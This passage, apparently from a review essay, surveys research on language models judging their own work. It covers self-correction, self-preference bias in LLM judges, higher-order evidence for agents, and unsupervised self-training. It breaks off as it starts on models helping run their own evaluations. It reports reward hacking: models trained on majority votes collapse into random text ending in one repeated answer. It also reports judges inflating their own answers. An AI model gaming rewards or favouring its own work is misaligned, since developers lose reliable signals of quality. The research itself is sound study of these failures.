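Self-correction can lower accuracy, because a model that reconsiders all its answers may abandon right ones. Suppose a model has answered 80 of 100 questions correctly. If it then fixes a fifth of its wrong answers but changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones, it gains four correct answers and loses eight. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones it could lose, so its checking has to be better for self-correction to help.

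Jin and colleagues found a small loss of this kind in 2026. They gave each model five rounds in which it graded its current answer, read its own verdict and explanation, and tried again. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the data set, the models ended up accepting a wrong answer to between 67% and 96% of the questions they had first got wrong, and they corrected at most 6%. The prompt for each new attempt asked for a "corrected answer", which may have encouraged the models to change answers that were already right.

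When MirageCheck supplied the verdicts, accuracy after five rounds was 41.3%. The better check prevented the damage, but the model would have done just as well by keeping its first answers. False approvals could do more lasting harm if a developer also used them to train the model.

### Better work or favouritism?

Developers often use language models as judges to compare the work of other models, and sometimes the judge's own work is among the entries. A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own work higher than the quality warrants. Early studies often measured this by counting the times a model chose its own answer over another model's. But a model that writes the better answer to 70 of 100 questions should choose its own answer 70 times, as a perfect judge would. Choosing it 80 times would be a reason to suspect self-preference.

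Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compared each judge's verdicts with "gold" judgements, the majority verdicts of three other strong models. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by this measure Qwen did not favour itself. The gold judgements are imperfect, however, and agreed with human annotators on only 74 of the 100 answers that both judged.

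By this measure, small models were far more biased than large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion weights, gave its own answers a win rate 41.7 percentage points above the gold win rate. For the version with 14 billion weights, the gap was only 2.1 points.

However, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will also look biased. Suppose a tiny model should win only 8% of its contests with a much stronger one. If it picks winners at random, it will pick its own answer 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 42 percentage points, although it has no preference for its own work.

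Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same competitor, and measured how likely the judge was to choose that answer. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

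When the researchers applied this control to the data Chen and colleagues released, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's apparent bias disappeared. On average, it gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of winning and other models' inferior answers almost exactly the same chance, so it was guessing.

Across 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. About half of the re-examined results were no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior summaries.

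Some larger models did keep a clear preference for their own answers. On MMLU questions it had got wrong, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own answer a 65.4% chance of beating the competing answer, 23.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This is consistent with the finding that larger models are less biased overall. Chen and colleagues averaged over all questions, while Roytburg and colleagues looked only at questions where the judge's answer was worse, and larger models have fewer of those. A strong judge may be fair on most questions and still favor its own wrong answers.

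The remaining preference could again come from the judge mistaking its own wrong answer for a correct one. But comparing the judge only with models that had given the same wrong answer produced similar, though less precise, results, so shared mistakes don't seem to explain the whole preference. The judge may also prefer its own way of explaining things, for instance.

### Human ratings and evenly matched answers

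Another way to separate bias from quality is to collect human ratings of the same answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this for 5,364 answers from nine models, which also acted as judges. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a related model)

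Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is the judge's bonus for its own work, and λ is its bonus for other models from the same developer. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the judge has no general leniency. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge will give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers slightly too high, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The inflation was only about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but most models scored above 0.9, so it could change their ranking.

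This comparison assumes that judges and people have similar preferences. If a judge rates numbered lists higher than people do, and also writes more of them, the regression may count its preference for lists as self-preference. When a judge's answers are better, noise in the human ratings can also inflate γ, because the regression then only partly adjusts for their quality.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked only at evenly matched answers. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers from 20 other models scores out of ten, and two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer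 both times. As a baseline, they measured how often the judge chose a given answer in equal pairs that didn't include its own work.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. These are the two extremes:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
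| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

A bias of 30 points is hard to dismiss, but the estimate depends on the two scoring models correctly judging which answers are equally good, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66 with each other. A judge that gives more weight to depth than the scoring models do, and also writes in more depth, would favour its own answers without recognising them as its own.

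The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in the most affected judges. Instead of scoring each answer separately, the judge picked the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer picked on most of these five criteria won. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

These studies give little support to the idea that language models generally favour their own answers, since some models favour those of others. A model's behaviour also may not carry over to its successors. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers in the 2025 study, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured other models' answers in the 2026 one, although the two studies used different methods. Developers therefore have to test the particular model they want to use as a judge.

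### Telling the judge whose work it is

A judge may also change its scores because of what it has been told about the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove differences in writing style, the study had each model choose 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing anything. Each model did this 30 times. The ten models then scored every selection from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

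When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. But some models made better selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections more than a point higher than the rest, and nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that had given nearly every selection the same few scores. After these changes, the average bonus judges gave their own selections was 0.003 points.

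In the second experiment, the researchers told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as the judge's own. The selection's true source had no significant effect.

All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. Six raised their scores for "own" work and lowered them for "other" work, compared with the scores they gave without a label. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work.

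The effect was smaller when the models judged research proposals. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1. The researchers didn't test questions with a known right answer, where a label might matter less.

A developer can avoid this effect by not telling the judge who wrote an answer. The check should happen in a fresh conversation, because when a model is asked "Are you sure?" straight after answering, the conversation shows that the answer is its own. But hiding the author won't stop a model from repeating its mistakes. The medical models weren't told whose answers they were marking and still accepted most of their own wrong ones.

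## When a model's self-assessment rejects its conclusion, which should give way?

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that checks a software library for security holes. The agent traces how one function handles input from untrusted users and correctly infers that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. Then an evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one have usually been faulty. The evaluator hasn't found a mistake in the reasoning, and the agent can't tell that there isn't one. The agent accepts that its conclusion is probably unjustified but keeps believing it.

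The library's code is first-order evidence, because it bears directly on whether the function is dangerous. The warning is higher-order evidence, because it bears on whether the agent reasoned well about the code, and only indirectly on the function. Philosophers call the agent's condition epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. A language model isn't akratic merely because it gives conflicting replies to two prompts. Agolli counts an agent as akratic only if it uses the conclusion in further reasoning and its judgement against the conclusion affects what it reports or checks.

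People face the same conflict, as two entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot has good evidence for a conclusion but learns that she may be short of oxygen, which can impair reasoning. It seems she should become less confident, yet her original evidence is as strong as before. In *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, a witness who saw a murder at close range picks a man out of a line-up, then reads that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. It isn't obvious whether the research should outweigh what the witness saw.

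### Three answers from philosophers

A common view is that a rational agent is never akratic, meaning that it never holds a belief while judging that it shouldn't. This view doesn't settle whether the agent should give up the belief or the judgement. A developer therefore goes beyond this view by programming an agent to withdraw every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, a rule that Agolli calls the veto.

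David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz defend views that support this step. They hold that the warning defeats the justification the code provided, so the agent should drop its conclusion. If it kept the conclusion, it could reason that the function is dangerous, that its evidence doesn't support this, and that its evidence must therefore be misleading in this case. It could dismiss any warning that way, which would be another form of bootstrapping. As Leon explains, Horowitz does allow that akrasia may be rational in special cases.

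Michael Titelbaum also thinks that akrasia is always irrational, but he reaches the opposite verdict about this agent. In his view, any mistake about what rationality requires is itself irrational. Since the code supports the conclusion, the agent should give up its judgement that the conclusion is unjustified. The difficulty is that an agent with a faulty argument may be just as sure that the evaluator is wrong.

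Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson think the model may keep both attitudes. The code can still justify the belief while the evaluator's record justifies the judgement against it, even though that judgement is mistaken. Dorst also argues that akrasia can be rational in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018). Grajner and Schmidt defend the ban on akrasia against this kind of view in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*.

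A developer can decide this before philosophers settle it, because the best argument for the veto is how well it works over many warnings. Lasonen-Aarnio makes most of that argument, although she thinks a belief may remain justified despite a warning in a particular case. If warnings are usually right, an agent that always defers to them does better than one that always ignores them. An agent that deferred only to accurate warnings would do better still, but she thinks such a disposition is "not normally humanly feasible". She compares this to climbers double-checking their equipment. A climber can't double-check only after making a mistake, because the climber would already have to know about the mistake that the check is supposed to find.

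### A thousand warnings

Agolli replies that an AI agent may be sensitive to mistakes that its self-assessment misses. The process that decides whether to keep a conclusion could use an internal signal that the self-assessment doesn't have access to. This signal only has to separate good warnings from bad ones well enough to do better than deferring to every warning.

Suppose the agent receives 1,000 warnings that its conclusions are unsound, and 900 of them are accurate. The other 100 concern sound conclusions, meaning that the agent responded competently to the information it had. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing. An agent that always defers to the warnings scores 0, while one that keeps every conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800. An agent that can't tell which warnings are accurate should therefore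 clearly defer.

Suppose the agent has a signal that appears in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound and 45 unsound ones and scores 50. This beats deferring because the signal is 19 times as common in sound cases, while unsound cases are only nine times as numerous. With a signal that appears in 80% of sound cases and 10% of unsound ones, the agent would lose ten points, even though that signal is eight times as common in sound cases.

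The self-assessment has a clue of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on one step of the argument. It approves a conclusion when the result is favourable and rejects it otherwise. Agolli's figures give four groups:

| Agent's decision | Self-assessment | Sound | Unsound | Self-assessment is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Approve | 38 | 1 | 38 of 39 times |
| Keep | Reject | 57 | 44 | 44 of 101 times |
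| Drop | Approve | 2 | 19 | 2 of 21 times |
| Drop | Reject | 3 | 836 | 836 of 839 times |

Letting the self-assessment veto the agent's conclusions lowers the score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. In those cases, the veto removes 57 sound conclusions and 44 unsound ones.

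Most of the self-assessment's good record comes from the 839 cases where the agent would have dropped the conclusion anyway. The 101 disputed cases are an unusual sample, because the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is much more common when the reasoning is sound. The disputed cases therefore include many of those where the self-assessment is mistaken.

The example shows that it can be right to overrule a reliable self-assessment, but slightly different numbers would make following it the better choice. If the signal were present in 10% of unsound cases, spread across the groups in the same proportions, the agent would score only 5. The disputed group would contain 57 sound conclusions and 88 unsound ones, and following the self-assessment would raise the score to 36. The self-assessment would still be right in 920 of 1,000 cases overall. Doubling the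 penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion, with the original signal, would have the same effect on the scores. A developer therefore has to know how often the self-assessment is right in disputes and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Why agreement is a bad target

An alternative to the veto is to train the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree, without specifying which should change. Agolli compares the security agent with an auditing agent that thinks somebody paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent has no other evidence. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. Both agents hold conclusions that their self-assessments reject, but only the auditor should withdraw its conclusion.

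Looking at many cases doesn't show which should give way if the only data are the agent's decisions and verdicts. Suppose two agents each reach 1,000 conclusions, and each agent's self-assessment rejects all of them, correctly in 900 cases. Each agent keeps 140 conclusions anyway, of which 95 are sound for the first agent and 45 for the second. An agent's score is the number of sound conclusions it keeps minus the number of unsound ones. A veto, which discards every rejected conclusion, lowers the first agent's score from 50 to 0 and raises the second's from −50 to 0. Making the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps, which Agolli calls the echo, raises the number of correct verdicts from 900 to 950 for the first agent and lowers it to 850 for the second.

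If training rewards a model when its conclusions and its self-assessment agree, the model can earn that reward either by dropping every conclusion its self-assessment rejects or by approving every conclusion it reaches. Training could therefore remove good conclusions or teach the model to approve bad ones. It could also penalise improvement. If an auditing agent's self-assessment gets better and starts to catch an invoice mistake it used to miss, the agent will contradict itself more often until it also learns to stop keeping conclusions that contain the mistake.

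A better repair, where possible, is to let the self-assessment use the signal. It would then count 57 of the 101 disputed conclusions as sound, about 56%, and approve them by the same better-than-even standard as before. This would remove the conflict without any loss to the agent. Giving the self-assessment a record of how often the agent has been right to resist warnings would also work. Relying on that record wouldn't repeat Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge, provided somebody had checked the agent's decisions against the facts.

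### Rejected but worth checking

Even when an agent shouldn't use its self-assessment to decide what to believe, the self-assessment can help it decide what to report. Suppose that, as with kept conclusions, an unchecked report earns one point if it is sound and loses one if it is unsound, and that each check deducts 0.2 points and reliably stops unsound reports. Reporting all 140 kept conclusions unchecked scores 50. Checking the 101 that the self-assessment rejected raises their contribution from 57 − 44 = 13 to 57 − 20.2 = 36.8, and the total to 73.8. Checking the 39 approved conclusions isn't worthwhile, because the agent would lose 7.8 points to catch one mistake.

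The self-assessment therefore identifies the right conclusions to check, but the agent shouldn't be forced to drop them. Agolli's proposed rule, Comparative Authority, is that a rejected conclusion warrants scrutiny, and that the agent should have to withdraw it only if evidence shows that such withdrawals improve the conclusions it keeps. An agent could also keep the conclusion but mark it as disputed, or postpone an action that it can't undo.

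Collecting that evidence may take many labels. If a developer labelled 101 disputed conclusions and found 57 sound, the result would be only about 1.3 standard errors from an even split, which is too close to say with confidence that the veto does harm.

### Does any real model work like this?

The argument depends on an agent having a signal of whether its reasoning is sound. The signal must affect which conclusions the agent keeps after a credible warning, but the agent's self-assessment must be unable to use it. As Agolli acknowledges, nobody has shown that a current model has such a signal. Orgad and colleagues trained probes that detect whether an answer is correct, but a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, for instance when two errors cancel out. Concept injection has shown that models report only some of their internal states, but not that the states they can't report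 include a signal of soundness.

The closest evidence is about confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. They then invented a second model, told Gemma its supposed accuracy and that it had chosen the other option, and let Gemma answer again.

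When the researchers hid Gemma's first answer and described the adviser as 50% to 70% accurate, Gemma nearly always switched answers if its confidence was below a certain level and abruptly became resistant above it. Confidence is the kind of signal Agolli has in mind, but Gemma used it badly. A calibrated agent choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma kept switching more than half the time until its confidence reached 77% when the adviser was described as 50% accurate, and 96% when the adviser was described as 70% accurate. With more accurate advisers, it almost always switched.

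A model may also resist changing its answer for reasons unrelated to the quality of its reasoning. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, Gemma changed its answer after contrary advice 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 39% when that answer was visible. The tendency to stick with a visible answer disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, likewise found that models are more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

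There is causal evidence that a model's confidence affects whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and altered its activations along a direction associated with confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed confidence down as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they pushed it up. They had found this direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining and cases where that preference was weak, so the direction may partly represent a willingness to answer. The experiment also didn't involve a warning about the model's reasoning.

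*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with Agolli's account. Four models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided in a later step whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

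In Agolli's agent, the process that keeps conclusions has information that the self-assessment lacks. In these models the two largely move together, and both leave out some of the information about correctness that the probabilities contain. That is closer to the echo, and a model like this would seldom reject a conclusion that it was going to keep. The two are still partly separate, since the probabilities helped to predict the later decision even after Kumaran controlled for stated confidence.

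A direct test would use investigations whose soundness the researchers already know, including some that reached true conclusions through bad reasoning and some that reached false ones through good reasoning about misleading data. Agolli suggests changing the candidate signal to see whether the agent keeps different conclusions while its self-assessment stays the same, then changing the evaluator's record to see whether only the self-assessment changes. The signal must also distinguish sound from unsound conclusions among those the self-assessment rejects. In the example, 60 of these are sound and 880 are unsound, so a sound conclusion must be about 15 times as likely as an unsound one to carry the signal for the signal to be worth following.

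Until someone has run such a test on a particular agent, its developer has no good reason to let the agent overrule a self-assessment that is usually right. Dropping the rejected conclusions is the better default, unless a sound one is valuable enough to justify checking them all. If one in ten is sound, checking is worthwhile when a sound conclusion is worth more than the effort of ten checks. Finding a real security hole in a widely used library probably meets that condition.

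## What happens when a model learns from its own verdicts?

A developer can also use a model's self-assessments to train it. A wrong verdict then affects the model's future answers as well as the one assessed. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Normally the reward depends on a label, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. Without labels, the developer can reward answers that match the majority of the model's attempts, that the model gives with high confidence, or that it rates highly when asked to judge them.

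Training can use judge ratings for work that has no single right answer, such as essays. But if the judge overrates numbered lists, training will produce more numbered lists, and the ratings will rise whether or not the essays improve. Votes and confidence have similar flaws, which researchers have studied in more detail because they can check the answers to mathematics problems afterwards.

### Learning from a vote

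Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. If it answers three times, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time. The gap widens with more answers. With 65 answers, the majority is right about 95% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second.

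Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result that more votes make the majority more likely to match the model's most probable answer, but can't make that answer correct. If that answer is wrong, the error is generally undetectable without outside supervision, like other consistent errors.

Training towards the vote strengthens whichever answer already leads. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that fully optimising a model for one round of voting multiplies the odds of the leading answer by a fixed factor, which depends on how strongly the training discourages change. Suppose the factor is 2 and there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. On 70 of them the right answer leads with 60%, and on the other 30 it trails with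 40%:

| Accuracy | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 questions where the right answer leads | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% |
| 30 questions where the wrong answer leads | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| All 100 questions | 54% | 60% | 64% | 67% |

The average rises by 13 points, but the model gets much worse on 30 questions. A developer without labels would see only that the model gives the same answer more often. The model's most common answer is right on 70% of the questions throughout, but it goes from giving that answer 60% of the time to 92%, so it ends up overconfident.

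He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 100% if the majority never changes and every round increases it. (The increases also mustn't shrink too quickly, or the probability could level off sooner.)

One remedy is to reward variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a model that is rewarded for agreeing with itself on one question, while another part of the training pulls it towards giving every answer equally often. With ten possible answers, if the strength of this pull is below 0.1, the model almost always commits to whichever answer led at the start. Above about 0.28, it ends up giving all ten answers equally often. In between, the result depends on where it started.

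A pull that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so no setting lets a right answer overtake a more common wrong one, though it can keep the right answer from disappearing. When Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to training on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model was more likely to get a problem right at least once in 32 attempts, but less accurate on a single attempt than with the vote alone.

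### When recognising an answer is easier than producing it

Self-training can still help if a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Yuda Song and colleagues formalised this difference, known as the generation-verification gap, in 2024. In the same year, Audrey Huang and colleagues described self-improvement as "sharpening". On their account, a model may already be able to find a better answer by writing several and choosing among them, and training teaches it to give that answer straight away. This makes the model's existing knowledge easier to use but doesn't add new knowledge.

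Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied when the gap exists for facts. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise correct facts before they could produce them, and the gap usually closed with more training. Training on unrelated facts reopened it, because the models' ability to produce the old answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

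The researchers then trained the models on a new answer to a question they had already learned to answer. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old answer and the new one. A developer who used those verdicts as rewards could therefore reinforce an outdated answer as readily as a current one.

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real events from 2002 to 2024. They could neither produce nor recognise facts that people have seldom written about, such as many old lottery results. They could recognise some better-covered facts without being able to produce them, and they could do both for recent share prices. Self-training on facts therefore probably helps most when a model can recognise a fact but not produce it. These tests may overstate the benefit, though, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers that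 the models had to reject. Models can be worse at rejecting their own mistakes, as happened when models marked their own answers about medical images.

Davidson and colleagues also define a version of the gap for self-improvement as the share of its own answers that a model judges correctly minus the share it gets right. This measure can be misleading. A model that gets 20% of its answers right and rejects all of them judges correctly 80% of the time, so it has a gap of 60 points even though it identifies none of the right answers. For training, it matters more whether the answers a model accepts are right more often than the ones it rejects.

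### Training on the test without the answers

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without the answer key. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers, and the most common one served as a provisional label. The model earned a reward of 1 for each answer that matched this label and 0 for each that didn't.

The gains in mathematics were large. The model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Training on the true answers to MATH-500 worked only slightly better. Training on one set of problems also improved the model's scores on the other sets. But on GPQA, a test of difficult four-option science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the largest gain among the six models in the main comparison was 4.9 points.

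Some of the improvement in mathematics may have come from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which suggests that difficulty wasn't its main obstacle. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it averaged 624 tokens and solved 71.2% of them. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which models improved even with spurious rewards.

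Training on majority votes made single answers from Zuo and colleagues' models more accurate than the original votes. On a set of problems called AMC, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were right over 20 percentage points more often than the original model's majority vote. This can happen because all the questions share the same weights. If each question were separate, training could at best make every single answer as good as the original vote. But if training on one problem encourages more careful algebra, the model may do better on another, and the next vote there may then pick the right answer.

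Zuo and colleagues also try to explain why training worked on AIME 2024, where the vote was initially right on only 37% of the questions. They found that 92% of the rewards were still correct. Suppose the true answer to a problem is 7, and in ten attempts a model answers 12 three times and gives seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 12, so those three answers are wrongly rewarded, but the other seven correctly get no reward.

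The 92% figure is only modestly better than a baseline that would have taught the model nothing. Because the model was right only 12.9% of the time, giving every answer a reward of zero would have been correct about 87% of the time. When the vote is wrong, only wrong answers earn a reward. The damage is limited because the wrong answers are scattered, so few attempts match the false label, but the improvement has to come mainly from questions where the vote is right.

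### How the gains end

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three larger sets of problems and tested it on problems from other sets. At its best, the model scored about twice as high as before training. With two of the training sets, its best score matched the best score from training on true answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. The model's test scores peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved, then fell sharply as the rewards jumped. The model had started to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes reward under the voting rule, because a model that answers "1" to everything always agrees with itself.

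Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay this collapse. A labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, was enough to show when to stop training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Taking the votes once from the original model and keeping them fixed made training more stable, with similar results. A model that answers "1" to everything is then rewarded only on problems where the original vote was "1". Fixing the votes prevents the collapse but doesn't correct votes that were wrong to begin with. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports steadier training when the reward doesn't come directly from the current model.

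A model's confidence can replace the majority vote as the reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), introduced self-certainty, which is higher when the model's next-token probabilities are further from uniform. He and colleagues compared self-certainty, majority voting and three other rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on DAPO. Training with majority votes at first matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising.

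How training failed depended on the reward. With self-certainty and majority voting, accuracy declined gradually. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 35% and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.003%. Two rewards based on average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since a phrase the model has already written several times is easy to predict.

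He and colleagues tuned the settings for all five rewards, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. This is good evidence that a simple engineering fix would not work for this model. The evidence about much larger models is weaker, since the models in these three studies had at most 32 billion weights.

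Very small training sets seem safer. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 AIME problems, probably because the model soon gave a consistent answer to each one and the reward then stopped changing it. On a large set, new problems keep pushing the model towards greater agreement among its answers to each problem, and giving every problem the same answer can become the easiest way to achieve that.

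He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

In a further test, the researchers trained the model on problems where the most rewarded attempt was usually wrong, and it began to solve two other problems correctly. This shows that reinforcing a mistake on one problem can improve answers to another. But the test favoured this result, because these were the two problems whose answers had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the researchers already knew that greater confidence could help with them.

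### Repeated reflection without training

A model can also keep revising its answers without making progress within a single conversation, without any change to its weights. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash to improve their own answers over ten rounds. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact, while in the rest it received no outside information.

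DeVilling measured how much of the text changed from one round to the next, on a scale where 0 means identical text. Without the check, the average change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop ranged from 37% for Gemini to 84% for Claude. With the check, the change was 28% higher in the fourth round than in the second.

Smaller edits aren't necessarily a bad sign, since the answer may already be good. DeVilling says that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly without the check, but gives no figures. The rise after the check is also hard to interpret, because a model that has just received a new fact will probably add it to the text, which changes the wording whether or not the answer becomes more accurate. The study therefore supports the modest claim that repeated requests to improve an answer soon produce little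 change in these three small models.

DeVilling goes further, concluding that a model can't learn from reflection without outside evidence. This is too strong, because a model can settle some questions by further calculation, such as whether its answer satisfies an equation. But more thinking may not help it work out who won a match last night.

### Why self-play in chess is different

A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules of chess, rather than the program, determine who wins. A program that rates its position as winning can still lose. If it instead stopped each game halfway and awarded the win to whichever side it rated as ahead, it would be training on its own evaluations, and an error in how it rated a type of position could persist however many games it played.

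Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that when the same family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements, a higher score may mean only that the models agree more. A system can improve without human supervision, but it needs some way to find out that it is wrong, such as an experiment or a proof checker.

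Chess programs do learn from their own judgements during training. A program may adjust its assessment of one position to match its assessment of a position a few moves later. This works because the chain of assessments ends with a real result. But that result is limited evidence of a move's quality, since it shows only what happened against one opponent. If a program trains against a copy of itself and both overlook the same strong reply, a bad move may win game after game. The rules guarantee that each game's result is accurate, but the program may not play the games that would expose its weaknesses.

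Absolute Zero and R-Zero both look like self-play for language models. In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself programming problems, and running the code determines the right answers. As in chess, the model can be confident about what a program will do and turn out to be wrong. In R-Zero, one model writes problems for another and is rewarded most when the second model is about 50% confident. The second model then learns from a majority vote among its own answers, even though the reward favours problems it is unsure about. If its most common answer is wrong, nothing in the training corrects it.

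## What happens when a model helps to run its own evaluation?

Developers now use models to help run the tests that inform decisions about releasing those same models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model and of the tests it ran on it.)

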